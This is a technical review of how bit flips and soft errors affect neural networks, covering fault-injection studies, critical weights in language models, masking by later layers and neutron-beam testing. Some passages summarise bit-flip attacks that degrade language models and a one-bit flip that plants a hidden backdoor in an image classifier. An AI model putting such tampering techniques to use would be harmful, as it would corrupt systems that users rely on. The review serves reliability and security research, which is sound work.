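One fault in a scheduler can produce many wrong results, but researchers often assume that one fault produces one wrong value. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021), for example, aims to detect a single wrong result in each matrix multiplication, because two soft errors are unlikely to occur within one layer. The paper excludes scheduler faults by assuming that the control logic has its own protection, so a chip without that protection needs a different test.

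Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured how much it matters to assume that a fault flips a single bit, using YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images. They compared flipping one bit, replacing one result with a random number, and replacing a result in every thread of a warp with either a random number or zero. A mixture of all four caused 3.53 times as many wrong detections as single flipped bits in FP16, and 8.66 times as many in FP32. The share of wrong detections from the mixture was also close to the share under a neutron beam, so testing with only single flipped bits made the network look far too resilient.

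Single-value injection can also overestimate the harm a fault does. Replacing one FP32 result with a random number changed the detections in 39.0% of runs, compared with about 27% for the mixture. Setting a result to zero did much less harm, even in all 32 threads of a warp. It changed the network's output in only 4.0% of runs, including changes that left the detections intact. These percentages are probably too high for ordinary images, because the researchers used only frames on which neutrons had already caused wrong detections, but the comparison between types of fault is more reliable.

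The wrong values in Tung and colleagues' simulations also differed in size from those a simple injection tool produces. About half were zeros, mostly because a control fault had stopped a calculation from writing its result. Of the rest, fewer than 40% had just one flipped bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often. A tool that flips one bit, with every bit equally likely, would corrupt too few values but make too many of them enormous. Whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk depends on which effect is larger in the network under test.

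Software tools can also overstate the risk because they start with a value that is already wrong. In the scheduler that Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues simulated, only 30.5% of the defects produced an error visible to software. Another 3.6% made the GPU hang, and the rest either never became active or had effects that disappeared inside the circuit. If a software test found that 40% of such errors changed a prediction (a made-up figure), about 12% of the defects would change one.

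## Whether any single weight matters

If training spreads what a network learns over many weights, no single weight should matter much. That claim can refer to the average harm from a random bit flip, the harm from the worst possible flip, or the odds that a random flip is harmful. A network can be resilient by one of these measures and fragile by another. As Segee warned in 1992, an average can hide a few very harmful faults. For example, if one flip in a million ruins a classifier and the rest do nothing, the average harm looks negligible.

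The right measure of resilience depends on the cause of the fault. Cosmic rays hit bits at random, so the relevant measure is how likely a random fault is to do harm. The worst case matters more when an attacker can choose which bit to change.

### The odds of hitting a harmful bit

Suppose a network's weights occupy N bits, and k of them are harmful when flipped. One random flip is harmful with probability k/N. If m flips strike at random, the probability that at least one of them is harmful is

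1 − (1 − k/N)^m

For a small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, N is 8,000. If k is 8, one flip has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. Ten flips raise this to about 1%, 693 flips to 50% and 2,995 to 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 50% chance of harm takes about 0.7 × N/k flips, and a 95% chance takes about 3 × N/k.

The formula treats each bit as either harmful or harmless. But several flips that are harmless on their own can cause harm together, and k depends on how much damage counts as harm.

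### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2019

Security researchers were the first to look for worst-case faults in deep networks, because they were concerned with attackers. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, showed that changing a single parameter, a bias, can be enough to make a classifier mislabel a chosen image. For example, raising the bias of the "truck" neuron in the last layer raises the "truck" score by the same amount on every image, so a large enough increase makes the classifier label every image "truck", however many spare weights the earlier layers have.

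A classifier that labels every image a truck is obviously broken, so Liu, Wei and colleagues also looked for changes that would leave predictions for other images unchanged. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) reports that these changes still lowered accuracy by 3.86% on handwritten digits and by 2.35% on small photographs. It also found changes that altered several chosen predictions without lowering overall accuracy, so measuring average accuracy can miss a harmful fault.

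These experiments let the attacker set a parameter to any value, whereas a hardware fault can only flip the bits already stored. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how flipping a single bit of a parameter affected a network's accuracy. They tested 19 image classifiers that stored their parameters in FP32. In eight small digit recognisers, they flipped every bit of every parameter and measured accuracy on the whole test set each time. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the largest networks they sampled 20,000 parameters, flipped only the highest exponent bit and used a tenth of the test images. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth.

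In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Most networks also had at least one parameter where a single bit flip cut accuracy by more than 90%. So many vulnerable parameters can't all be individually important, since pruning can often remove more than half of a classifier's weights. They were vulnerable because the flip made their values enormous. Hong and colleagues counted the harmful flips by direction in five of the networks, and all of those flips went from 0 to 1.

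The other half of the parameters were mostly negative. A huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU replaces with zero. When Hong and colleagues swapped ReLU for a variant that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable parameters in one digit recogniser rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

They also tested whether extra weights help. Doubling the width of every layer in that digit recogniser gave it about four times as many parameters and about four times as many vulnerable ones, so the vulnerable share stayed at 50%. Dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing neurons, reduced the share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Both results are to be expected if the damage comes from the size of the corrupted value, but they count against the idea that over-parameterisation protects a network from bit flips.

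Hong and colleagues estimated the odds of damage from random bit flips by assuming that only the highest exponent bit of each 32-bit parameter is dangerous. In VGG16, 42.1% of the parameters were vulnerable, so about 1.32% of all the bits are harmful, or roughly 58 million out of 4.4 billion. At that rate, 53 random flips would give an even chance of losing more than a tenth of the accuracy, and 226 flips would give a 95% chance.

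Hong and colleagues tested this by simulating bit flips at uncontrolled places in the memory of a running VGG16, based on measurements of 12 real memory set-ups, with 25 runs for each. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs lost more than a tenth of the network's accuracy, but the number varied widely depending on how easily the memory's bits flipped. In the least harmful case they describe, only one run did damage, but in that run a single flip removed 99.9% of the network's accuracy. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed, so the damage was almost always silent.

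Hong and colleagues' finding that 1.32% of flips are harmful seems to contradict an earlier experiment they cite, in which random errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. At that rate, 2,600 flips would include about 34 harmful ones. The most likely explanation is that the earlier experiment used a number format or a type of error that can't produce huge values. Hong and colleagues also found that the format matters. When they converted a digit recogniser to 8-bit integers, the number of vulnerable parameters fell from 30,686 to zero.

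That zero applies to one flip at a time in one small network. In the best-known result on 8-bit networks, Adnan Rakin and colleagues (2019) searched for small groups of bits that do great harm when flipped together. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that flipping 13 bits they chose, out of 93 million in ResNet-18, cut the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand classes. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than 1%. *BitFlipScope* also summarises tests on 11 network designs, in which between 2 and 24 chosen flips were enough to severely damage accuracy. ResNet needed more than 20, while MobileNet-V2, a compact network made for phones and one of the most fragile tested, lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two.

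### Finding the harmful bits in a driving network

In *BinFI*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) studied accidental soft errors instead of attacks. They wanted to locate every critical bit so that engineers could protect only those. Two of their networks steer a car from camera images. Steering angles have no natural dividing line between right and wrong, so they counted a flip as critical if it moved the angle too far from the correct one, using thresholds of 5, 30 and 60 degrees.

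The researchers first flipped every bit in the outputs of selected operations. In a steering network designed by NVIDIA, 2,267,185 of 4,289,160 bits (52.9%) were critical at the 5-degree limit, and 40.9% were still critical at 60 degrees. In a classifier that recognises traffic signs, 18.0% of bits were critical.

Two features of the experiment raise these figures. Chen and colleagues used the wide 32-bit fixed-point format that had done badly in the 2017 tests by Li, Hari and colleagues, and they counted only faults that had already reached the software. The results show that the harm from a random flip depends on the system under test. But they concern activations, not stored weights, so they don't directly test whether a single weight matters.

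*BinFI* also explains why random fault injection is good for measuring average resilience but poor at finding the worst cases. Chen and colleagues did as many random injections as there were bits and found only about 63% of the critical ones, because random picks often repeat. With N bits, the probability that N random flips hit a particular bit at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for any large N. With a fifth as many injections, random testing found at most about 19% of the critical bits in the steering networks, but it still estimated the overall share of critical bits to within about 0.12 percentage points.

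Their own method, also using about a fifth of the injections that exhaustive testing needs, found more than 98% of the critical bits in every network. It relies on the fact that, in most of a network's operations, a larger input error produces a larger output error. If flipping a middle bit is harmless, flipping a lower bit of the same number in the same direction is almost certainly harmless too, so the method can skip the lower bit.

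### Single weights in language models

Even a language model with billions of weights can depend on a single one, so numbers alone don't give protection. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one particular weight to zero ruined a model's ability to produce text. Its perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this "super weight", lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

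This is stronger evidence against the premise than the results on FP32 classifiers, where almost any weight could do harm once it became enormous. A missing weight is the mildest possible fault, and pruned networks and Hopfield's memory tolerate that kind of damage well. Pruning experiments that remove only weights that contribute little don't reveal a weight whose loss is harmful.

In 2025, several studies looked for single bits with the same effect. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. It considered only flips that left the weight within the normal range for its layer, which rules out the enormous values behind most of the earlier results. It measured accuracy on 100 questions each from MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exams, and a test that asks whether a film review is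 positive or negative.

In BF16, flipping one chosen bit pushed every model below chance on both tests. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 68% to zero on MMLU. Guessing would score 25%, so a zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. When Guo and colleagues restricted flips to 8-bit integer weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three cases took three to seven flips. When they also allowed flips in the few parameters that an 8-bit model keeps in a longer format, one flip was enough in all 14.

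They counted between 8 and 53 such bits per BF16 model on MMLU. They evaluated only the 100 most promising candidates at a time, so there may be more. The four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, had 53, 15, 38 and 40, so size made no clear difference. Llama 3.1 had 52 among about 128 billion bits, so a random flip would have about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of hitting one. These odds exclude flips that make a weight enormous, which are probably much more common in BF16.

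Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, compared the effects of changing chosen bits and random bits in compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models. Mean accuracy was 5.2% for the most damaging group of chosen bits and 57.3% for the random ones. They don't make clear how many bits they changed in each trial, so the figures support the conclusion that the chosen bits did more damage, but aren't precise estimates of either effect. They also report that smaller models were more fragile, a pattern that doesn't appear in the counts by Guo and colleagues.

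Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study that flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights and saw no obvious loss of performance. Whether a network seems resilient can therefore depend heavily on which faults a researcher tries.

Importance can also be concentrated in parts of a model larger than a single weight. In many recent language models, known as mixtures of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that a small set of experts largely determines when a model stops writing. Across four models, switching off an average of fewer than four experts made the output about 60 times as long, though the text still mostly made sense. Switching off 50 random experts had a far smaller effect. A test of accuracy alone could miss this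 failure, because the answers may still be right.

*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports that flipping one bit can plant a similarly hidden flaw in an image classifier. The flaw, called a backdoor, appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The worst flip for a user may therefore be one that barely changes average accuracy.

### How large activations concentrate importance

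Most of these studies chose which bits to flip, but Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, began with random flips. They ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. In each trial, they flipped each bit in the model's main weight matrices with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴. These matrices contain about 680 million bits, so each trial flipped a different random set of roughly 200,000.

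Most trials left the model's perplexity close to normal even with 200,000 bits wrong, which is impressive evidence of average resilience. But in 26 trials (5.2%), perplexity rose above 100, which Liu and Chen define as catastrophic, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442. For representative failures, they narrowed down the set of flipped bits and tested the remaining candidates one at a time. Some of these bits reproduced the collapse on their own.

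The formula gives a rough idea of how many such bits the model might have. If every collapse came from a single bit, and each of k critical bits flips with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^k = 0.052

and k is about 180. That would be one critical bit in about four million. The true number could be lower, because Liu and Chen traced only some of the collapses, and others may have needed several flips together.

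The critical bits they traced all belonged to weights that multiply the same activation. A language model passes activations between layers as a long list, and each position in the list is called a channel. In one layer of OPT-125M, channel 706 reached about 6, while most nearby channels had values between about −0.2 and 0.2.

A wrong weight changes the sum more when it multiplies a larger activation. Suppose a flip changes a weight by 0.1. If the weight multiplies an activation of 0.2, the sum changes by 0.02. If it multiplies the activation of 6 in channel 706, the sum changes by 0.6, 30 times as much. An 8-bit format limits the error in the weight, but a large activation can still magnify that error.

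Such channels are common in language models and tend to be large whatever the input. They violate the averaging argument's assumption that all terms contribute equally. In a sum of 1,000 equal terms, each accounts for 0.1% of the total, but a term 30 times as large as the others accounts for about 3%. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that super weights are connected with the same phenomenon, because they produce rare, extremely large activations that the rest of the model depends on. A weight can therefore be critical because it creates a large activation or because it multiplies one.

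Liu and Chen's proposed defence supports this explanation. It mixes the channels before the multiplication to spread the large values over many positions, and adjusts the weights to keep the correct result essentially the same. None of the models treated this way collapsed in tests of 1,000 random trials. The defence changed how evenly the computation was distributed, but hardly changed what the models had learned or how many weights they had. Segee's experiments in 1992 had suggested the same explanation.

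### Bad luck and bad intent

Defenders of the redundancy argument can accept all of this and reply that the worst cases hardly ever happen by chance. *Lightning*, a study of deliberately induced faults, found that well-trained models are robust to random faults but have sensitive components that a precisely placed fault can exploit. The trials on OPT-125M also support the reply, because about 95% of them ended without a collapse despite an error rate far above anything normal hardware would produce.

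The strength of the reply depends on the network and its number format, as the table shows. The last two columns are calculated from the studies' results.

| Network and format | Harm counted | Share of bits that are harmful | Random flips for an even chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, FP32 (Hong and colleagues) | Loses more than a tenth of its accuracy | 1 in 76 | 53 |
| OPT-125M, INT8 (Liu and Chen) | Perplexity above 100 | About 1 in 4 million | About 2.6 million |
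| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 (Guo and colleagues) | Accuracy below guessing, with the weight still in its normal range | At least 1 in 2.5 billion | At most 1.7 billion |

The rows count different kinds of harm, so they can't be used to rank the three networks. The last row excludes the flips that account for most of the harm in the first. But the rows do show that most random flips are harmless in all three networks, and that this is reassuring for only some of them. For VGG16 in FP32, almost 99% of flips do little harm, but a few dozen flips are still likely to include a damaging one.

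The low odds that a random fault will hit a critical bit do not protect a model from an attacker. The attacks on language models by Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the model and can flip a particular bit in the memory of the machine running it. Both conditions are demanding, though the first is easy to meet for models whose weights are public. Critical bits are harder to find when they are rare, but Guo and colleagues needed only tens of minutes of computing to find theirs.

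The harm from accidental faults depends as much on the number of flips as on the odds that each one is harmful. An estimate for one set of chips is 20.5 flips per megabit per billion hours. At that rate, VGG16's weights would have a flip about every 15 months if the memory had no error correction. A single copy would take about 67 years to accumulate the 53 flips that give a 50% chance of harm, and reloading the weights from time to time would reset the count. But a million copies running at once would have about 90 flips an hour, and on average about one of those would be harmful. At the same flip rate, there would be about one collapse every 30 years among a million copies of OPT-125M in 8-bit integers.

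## What later layers absorb

Most random bit flips leave a network's answer unchanged, and spare weights explain only part of this. A wrong value passes through activation functions, pooling, normalisation and the final ranking of the classes, and each step can shrink or remove the error. The fourth premise of the argument from redundancy is that these steps absorb most of the error. The evidence for this premise is stronger than for the first three, but it mostly concerns small errors.

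### ReLU and pooling

ReLU limits the harm from negative errors, however large. If the correct sum is −2 and a fault changes it to −1,000,000, the next layer receives 0 either way. If a fault turns a sum of 3 into a negative number, the next layer receives 0 instead of 3, which is no worse than losing one neuron. In the road-scene network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested, ReLU could turn even minus infinity into 0. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a layer's biases did more harm in layers where more of the biases were positive, because ReLU set most of the hugely negative sums to 0.

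ReLU has no upper limit, however, unlike the sigmoid functions in Piuri's small networks. A sigmoid returns 0.62 for a sum of 0.5. If a fault raises the sum to 1,000, the sigmoid returns 1, an error of only 0.38, but ReLU returns 1,000.

The table shows how pooling treats errors in a patch of four activations.

| Fault | Activations | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.7 |
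| 0.4 becomes 1.2 | 1.7, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 becomes 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 becomes 1,000 | 1.7, 1,000, 0.9, 0.2 | 1,000 |

Max pooling usually removes small errors, and if the largest value is lost, the second largest partly makes up for it. But max pooling always selects a huge positive corrupted value and discards the correct values around it.

### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales activations to keep them in a convenient range. AlexNet's original design uses local response normalisation, which divides each activation by

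(2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

S is the sum of the squares of five activations, which are the one being rescaled and its four nearest neighbours at the same position in adjacent channels. If one activation is 100 and those around it are 50, S is 20,000 and the divisor is about 2.8, so the 100 becomes 35 and each neighbouring 50 becomes 18. If a fault turns the 100 into 10,000, the divisor rises to about 1,000. The wrong value shrinks to 10, but its four neighbours each shrink to 0.05, which leaves moderate errors in all five values.

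Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer of each network and measured how far the activations in later layers were from their correct values. The distance fell sharply after normalisation in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but stayed roughly level in NiN and ConvNet, which have no normalisation layers. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers, which are each followed by normalisation, were also the least likely to change the prediction.

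Transformers commonly use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so a single outlier affects every value in the list. The list 2, 4, 6, 8 normally becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34. If the 8 turns into 1,000, the result is −0.58, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73. No value is large now, but the three undamaged ones are almost identical, which leaves the next layer little information about how they differed. *CREATE* (2026) reports a related effect in an embodied AI system, in which a planner decides what to do and a controller carries it out. Errors badly skewed the results of normalisation in the planner, but the results in the controller stayed moderate.

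Batch normalisation, which the road-scene network uses, can make errors worse. During inference it divides by a standard deviation fixed in training, so an outlier does not increase the divisor. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that this standard deviation was usually well below 1. Dividing by 0.1, for example, makes an error ten times larger. In their tests, values that were already huge often became infinite. Merging the batch normalisation layers into the convolutions before them removed the most sensitive parameters but made the convolutions' biases more sensitive.

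### The final ranking

An error changes a classifier's label only if it gives another class the highest score. If "truck" scores highest at 8 and "bird" scores 5, an error that adds 2 to "bird" does not change the label, and neither does one that adds 1,000 to both.

In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) turn this into a formula. They assume that many random errors add up to normally distributed noise in each score. With two classes, the chance that the ranking survives is

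Φ(d / (√2 × σ))

d is the leader's margin, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d = 3, the ranking fails about 1.7% of the time if σ = 1 and 24% of the time if σ = 3.

With more classes, more rivals might overtake the leader. The next table extends the example, using the general formula and assuming every rival trails by 3.

| Number of classes | Chance that the answer changes |
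|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 59% |

In practice, most competing classes score much further below the top class, so the effect is weaker, but simulations with the classifier VGGNet-11 confirmed its direction. With fewer classes, the classifier's accuracy fell more slowly as errors became more frequent. The formula applies to many modest errors adding up, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of a single bit flip that makes one score enormous.

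Wider margins should make a classifier more resilient. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes work by Wasim and colleagues, who widened the margins of image classifiers by using text descriptions to set the final layer's starting weights. The classifiers became less sensitive to faults in their activations.

The ranking gives little protection against a large error in the last layer. The road-scene network ends with six biases, one for each class it can assign to a pixel. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a positive bias makes the network assign that class to every pixel, while flipping the same bit of a negative bias stops it from ever assigning that class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated from the signs of the biases and the frequency of each class that such a flip would change 37.29% of pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

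### How much AlexNet absorbed

The best-known masking figures come from the 2017 fault injections by Li and colleagues. In AlexNet running in FP16, ReLU or pooling masked an average of 84.36% of faults before they reached the last layer. Of the faults that did reach it, only about 5.5% changed the ranking. These results strongly support the fourth premise.

Faults in the first layer changed values in the last layer 19.38% of the time, compared with 1.63% for faults in the fifth. Yet first-layer faults were among the least likely to cause a wrong prediction, because normalisation had made their errors small, even though those errors had more chances to spread. Li and colleagues concluded that the size of the wrong values matters more than their number.

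The same conclusion means that a masking rate of 84.36% is compatible with poor protection against the most dangerous faults. The rate is an average over all bit positions, and most flips in FP16 hit bits that would rarely change a prediction anyway. Pooling also removes small errors far more readily than huge positive ones, so the huge ones are overrepresented among the errors that get through.

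Faults also did more harm near the end of the network. AlexNet's correct values run into the hundreds in the first layer, but in the last they range only from −5.5 to 15.8. A wrong value of 100 that would look normal in the first layer would therefore dominate the ranking in the last. Li and colleagues add that the final layers are fully connected, so an error spreads to every activation of the next layer.

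### Whether depth helps

If every layer absorbed some of the error, deeper networks would be safer. Li and colleagues tested AlexNet and ConvNet in the same 16-bit fixed-point format. A bit flip in the accelerator's large shared buffer changed AlexNet's prediction 0.16% of the time and ConvNet's 69.70% of the time. The researchers attribute ConvNet's fragility largely to its having only five layers.

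Huang and colleagues argue that depth makes no direct difference. A layer that multiplies and adds treats errors and correct values alike, so if it doubles the typical activation, it also doubles the typical error. In their notation, with m terms in each sum,

variance of new activations ≈ m × variance of weights × variance of old activations

variance of new errors ≈ m × variance of weights × variance of old errors

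The ratio of error to activation therefore stays about the same from layer to layer. The derivation ignores activation functions, which can filter out errors, but the ratio varied only slightly in simulations of VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18. Data from Li and colleagues partly support this, because faults in any of NiN's 12 convolutional layers were about equally likely to change the prediction.

ConvNet's fragility may have more to do with the number format than with its depth. Its first-layer activations lie between about −1.5 and 1.4, but the format allows values up to 32, so a flip can produce a value more than 20 times as large as any correct one. AlexNet's early activations fill the whole range. ConvNet also lacks normalisation, so depth is only one of several differences between the two networks.

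A circuit-level simulation of a small accelerator raises a similar problem. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) compares a network of three fully connected layers with LeNet, a convolutional network. Both recognise handwritten digits, but a fault was one-tenth as likely to be critical in LeNet. The paper attributes this to LeNet's "inherent redundancy", but its convolutions and pooling could also have helped.

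### Comparing networks

In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) flipped random bits in the stored weights of six image and speech networks, all in the same 16-bit format, to find the highest bit error rate that did not reduce each network's accuracy. That rate ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN, a small digit recogniser, a 1,500-fold difference.

Much of that difference comes from size. VGG16's weights occupy about 2.2 billion bits, so its limit corresponds to roughly nine flipped bits. LeNetCNN's weights occupy about 9.6 million bits, so its limit corresponds to about 58. VGG16 tolerated fewer flips in total despite having more than 200 times as many weights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that spare weights provide protection.

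Reagen and colleagues also found that some layers of a network tolerated error rates up to 2,781 times higher than others, and that activations were up to 50 times more resilient than weights. Weights are probably less resilient because the network reuses them across a whole image. Huang and colleagues point out that a wrong activation affects only a small window in each channel.

The most favourable summary of the evidence is a 2025 compilation by Li and colleagues, in which the chance that a transient error changes a network's output ranges from about 0.0009 to 0.016, or roughly 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 60. The table shows some of the entries.

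| Network | Format | Where the errors were | Chance of a changed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | FP32 | Flip-flops and memory | 1.62% |
| VGG16 | 32-bit fixed-point | Neuron outputs | 1.04% |
| AlexNet | INT8 | Neuron outputs | 0.80% |
| ShuffleNet | INT8 | Neuron outputs | 0.70% |
| ResNet50 | INT8 | Neuron outputs | 0.25% |
| VGG19 | INT8 | Neuron outputs | 0.15% |
| Comma.ai driving network | 32-bit fixed-point | Neuron outputs | 0.092% |

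Li and colleagues conclude that these networks are "naturally highly resilient", while noting that the studies used different fault types and number formats. These differences make it risky to rank the networks. VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design, but their figures differ sevenfold, probably because of the formats. The INT8 entries are easier to compare because they come from a single study. Among those, AlexNet is about five times as sensitive as VGG19.

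The compilation also leaves out the worst results from 2017, including ConvNet's and AlexNet's 7.19% in the wide fixed-point format, so 1.6% is not an upper limit. It still shows that about 99% or more of injected errors do no harm in many common set-ups.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them, may absorb errors better still. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) flipped random bits in the results of multiplications and additions in networks that all used 8-bit integers (*Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*). ResNet18 began to lose accuracy at about three errors per 10 billion bits, and the transformers Swin-T and CaiT at about nine. The transformers' accuracy also fell more gradually.

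Xue and colleagues attribute much of the transformers' resilience to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights between 0 and 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fault raises the second score to 1,000, its weight can't exceed 1, which limits the size of the error. But the other two weights drop to 0, so the network ignores those patches. The most fragile parts of the transformers were the feed-forward blocks, which have no softmax and perform a large share of the operations.

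In the road-scene network, unlike in AlexNet, faults in early weights did more harm than faults in late ones. Its skip connections carry early activations directly to later layers, bypassing many of the steps that might have absorbed an error. Its deepest layers contributed so little to the output that most bit flips there had no effect, except those that produced a NaN.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also pruned 99% of this network's parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. A bit flip was more likely to change the pruned version's output, which suggests that the spare weights had been absorbing some faults. But the pruned version needs only about a hundredth of the memory, so particles would hit it far less often.

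On Arm's small Ethos-U55 accelerator, masking depends on which part of the chip a fault strikes. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors were likely to disappear if they occurred in the unit that applies activation functions, but not if they occurred in the unit that directs the flow of data, which has almost the same area. A fault in the data-flow unit can send correct numbers to the wrong place, which activation functions cannot fix.

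Of the three networks tested, the smallest, a ten-class image classifier, was the most resilient on every version of the chip. This is the opposite of ConvNet's result and another reason not to assume that small networks are generally fragile. The largest, a speech recogniser, was the least resilient. It had more opportunities to fail, both because of its size and because a single wrong word in its transcript counted as an error.

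### Outputs without a ranking

A steering network outputs an angle, so an error of 2 degrees in its output is passed on to the car. Segee's networks had the same disadvantage when they computed a sine. A classifier whose leading score is ahead by 3, by contrast, still gives the same label after an error of 2 in one score. ReLU, pooling and normalisation can still absorb errors earlier in a network that outputs a number, but it has no final step that maps many slightly different results to the same answer.

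Engineers can create a margin by deciding how large a steering error the car can tolerate. Tyagi and colleagues argue that each task needs its own definition of a harmful error because tasks differ in how much error they mask. In the tests by Chen and colleagues on NVIDIA's steering network, about three-quarters of the bit flips that moved the angle by more than 5 degrees moved it by more than 60, so even a very lenient definition would have counted most of them as harmful. The wide number format used in these tests probably mattered more than the lack of a ranking.

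The 2025 compilation cites the same study but gives 0.12% instead of 52.9% for NVIDIA's network and 0.1% instead of 18.0% for a traffic-sign classifier. It doesn't explain these differences or state how large a steering error had to be to count. Its low figures for driving networks are therefore weak evidence that such networks are safer than classifiers.

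## What particle beams and data centres show

Most of the results so far come from errors that researchers simulated or injected through software. Real chips may behave differently, because natural faults also occur in circuits that these methods leave out. The two main ways to check are to put a working chip in a particle beam and to study chips that have produced errors in a data centre.

### How a neutron-beam test works

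A chip at ground level may run for centuries before a neutron changes its output, so researchers use a beam that speeds up the process. At ChipIr, a British facility, the neutrons have a similar mix of energies to natural ones but can be up to a billion times as numerous, as Oliver explains. A test has five steps:

1. The researchers run the network on known images and save the correct outputs.
2. They put the chip in the beam and run the same images repeatedly, while a computer outside the beam compares each output with the saved one.
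3. They count every difference as a silent data corruption and note which ones are critical. If the program crashes or hangs, a monitoring system records this and restarts it, switching the power off and on if necessary.
4. They divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre. The result is called the cross-section.
5. They multiply the cross-section by the natural flow of neutrons, usually taken as 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level.

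The last two steps give the failure rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours:

cross-section = errors / neutrons per cm²

FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹

Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested Google's Coral, a small, low-power accelerator that calculates with 8-bit integers. When it ran the image classifier ResNet-50, its cross-section for silent corruption was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ cm². That is one wrong output for every 59 million neutrons per square centimetre. The beam delivered that many in about 15 seconds, whereas at sea level it would take about 520 years. The failure rate comes to about 220 FIT. (The paper gives 270, which doesn't match its own measurements.)

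Error rates measured in a beam can be scaled down to natural conditions only if errors come one at a time. Two particles striking during the same run might have a combined effect that almost never occurs in nature. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore kept the rate below one error per thousand runs.

Critical corruptions are harder to measure because they are rarer. In ResNet-50 on the Coral, only 0.11% of silent corruptions changed the predicted class, so observing ten such changes would take about 39 hours of beam time. Rech Junior and colleagues had 241 hours for 16 programs, so their critical percentages for the most resilient networks are probably based on only a few events.

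### What beams and software can each see

A particle beam hits the whole chip, including the schedulers and control circuits that most software fault-injection tools can't reach. Beam tests also measure how often errors occur, which software injection can't do.

In a beam experiment, researchers see only the output, so if a network labels a truck as a bird, they can't tell whether the neutron hit a multiplier, a buffer or a scheduler. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* uses circuit simulation for this reason. With software injection, researchers know which value they corrupted and can follow the error from layer to layer.

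Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, points out that software injection is fairly realistic for memory, where a fault flips one or more stored bits. It is much less realistic for arithmetic and control circuits, where the effect of a fault on the result is hard to predict. A detailed circuit simulation could show both the cause and the effect, but Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that testing a single version of a matrix multiplication this way would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

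Beam experiments and error injection work best together. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, for example, used beam results to check that their mixture of injected errors was realistic.

### Graphics processors in the beam

Fernandes dos Santos, Rech and their colleagues tested two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and the newer V100. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruptions in every set-up. The researchers suggest this is because the GPU and its host computer must synchronise often, and a fault during synchronisation can stop the program. Software studies of neural networks often count only wrong outputs, so they can miss these more common failures.

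Two complex networks, ResNet and the object detector Faster R-CNN, had more than ten times as many silent corruptions as YOLO. The researchers explain that a more accurate network usually needs more computation, which exposes more of the chip to neutrons. They published only relative rates because the absolute ones are commercially sensitive. Nobody can therefore use the published results to calculate a FIT rate for a car.

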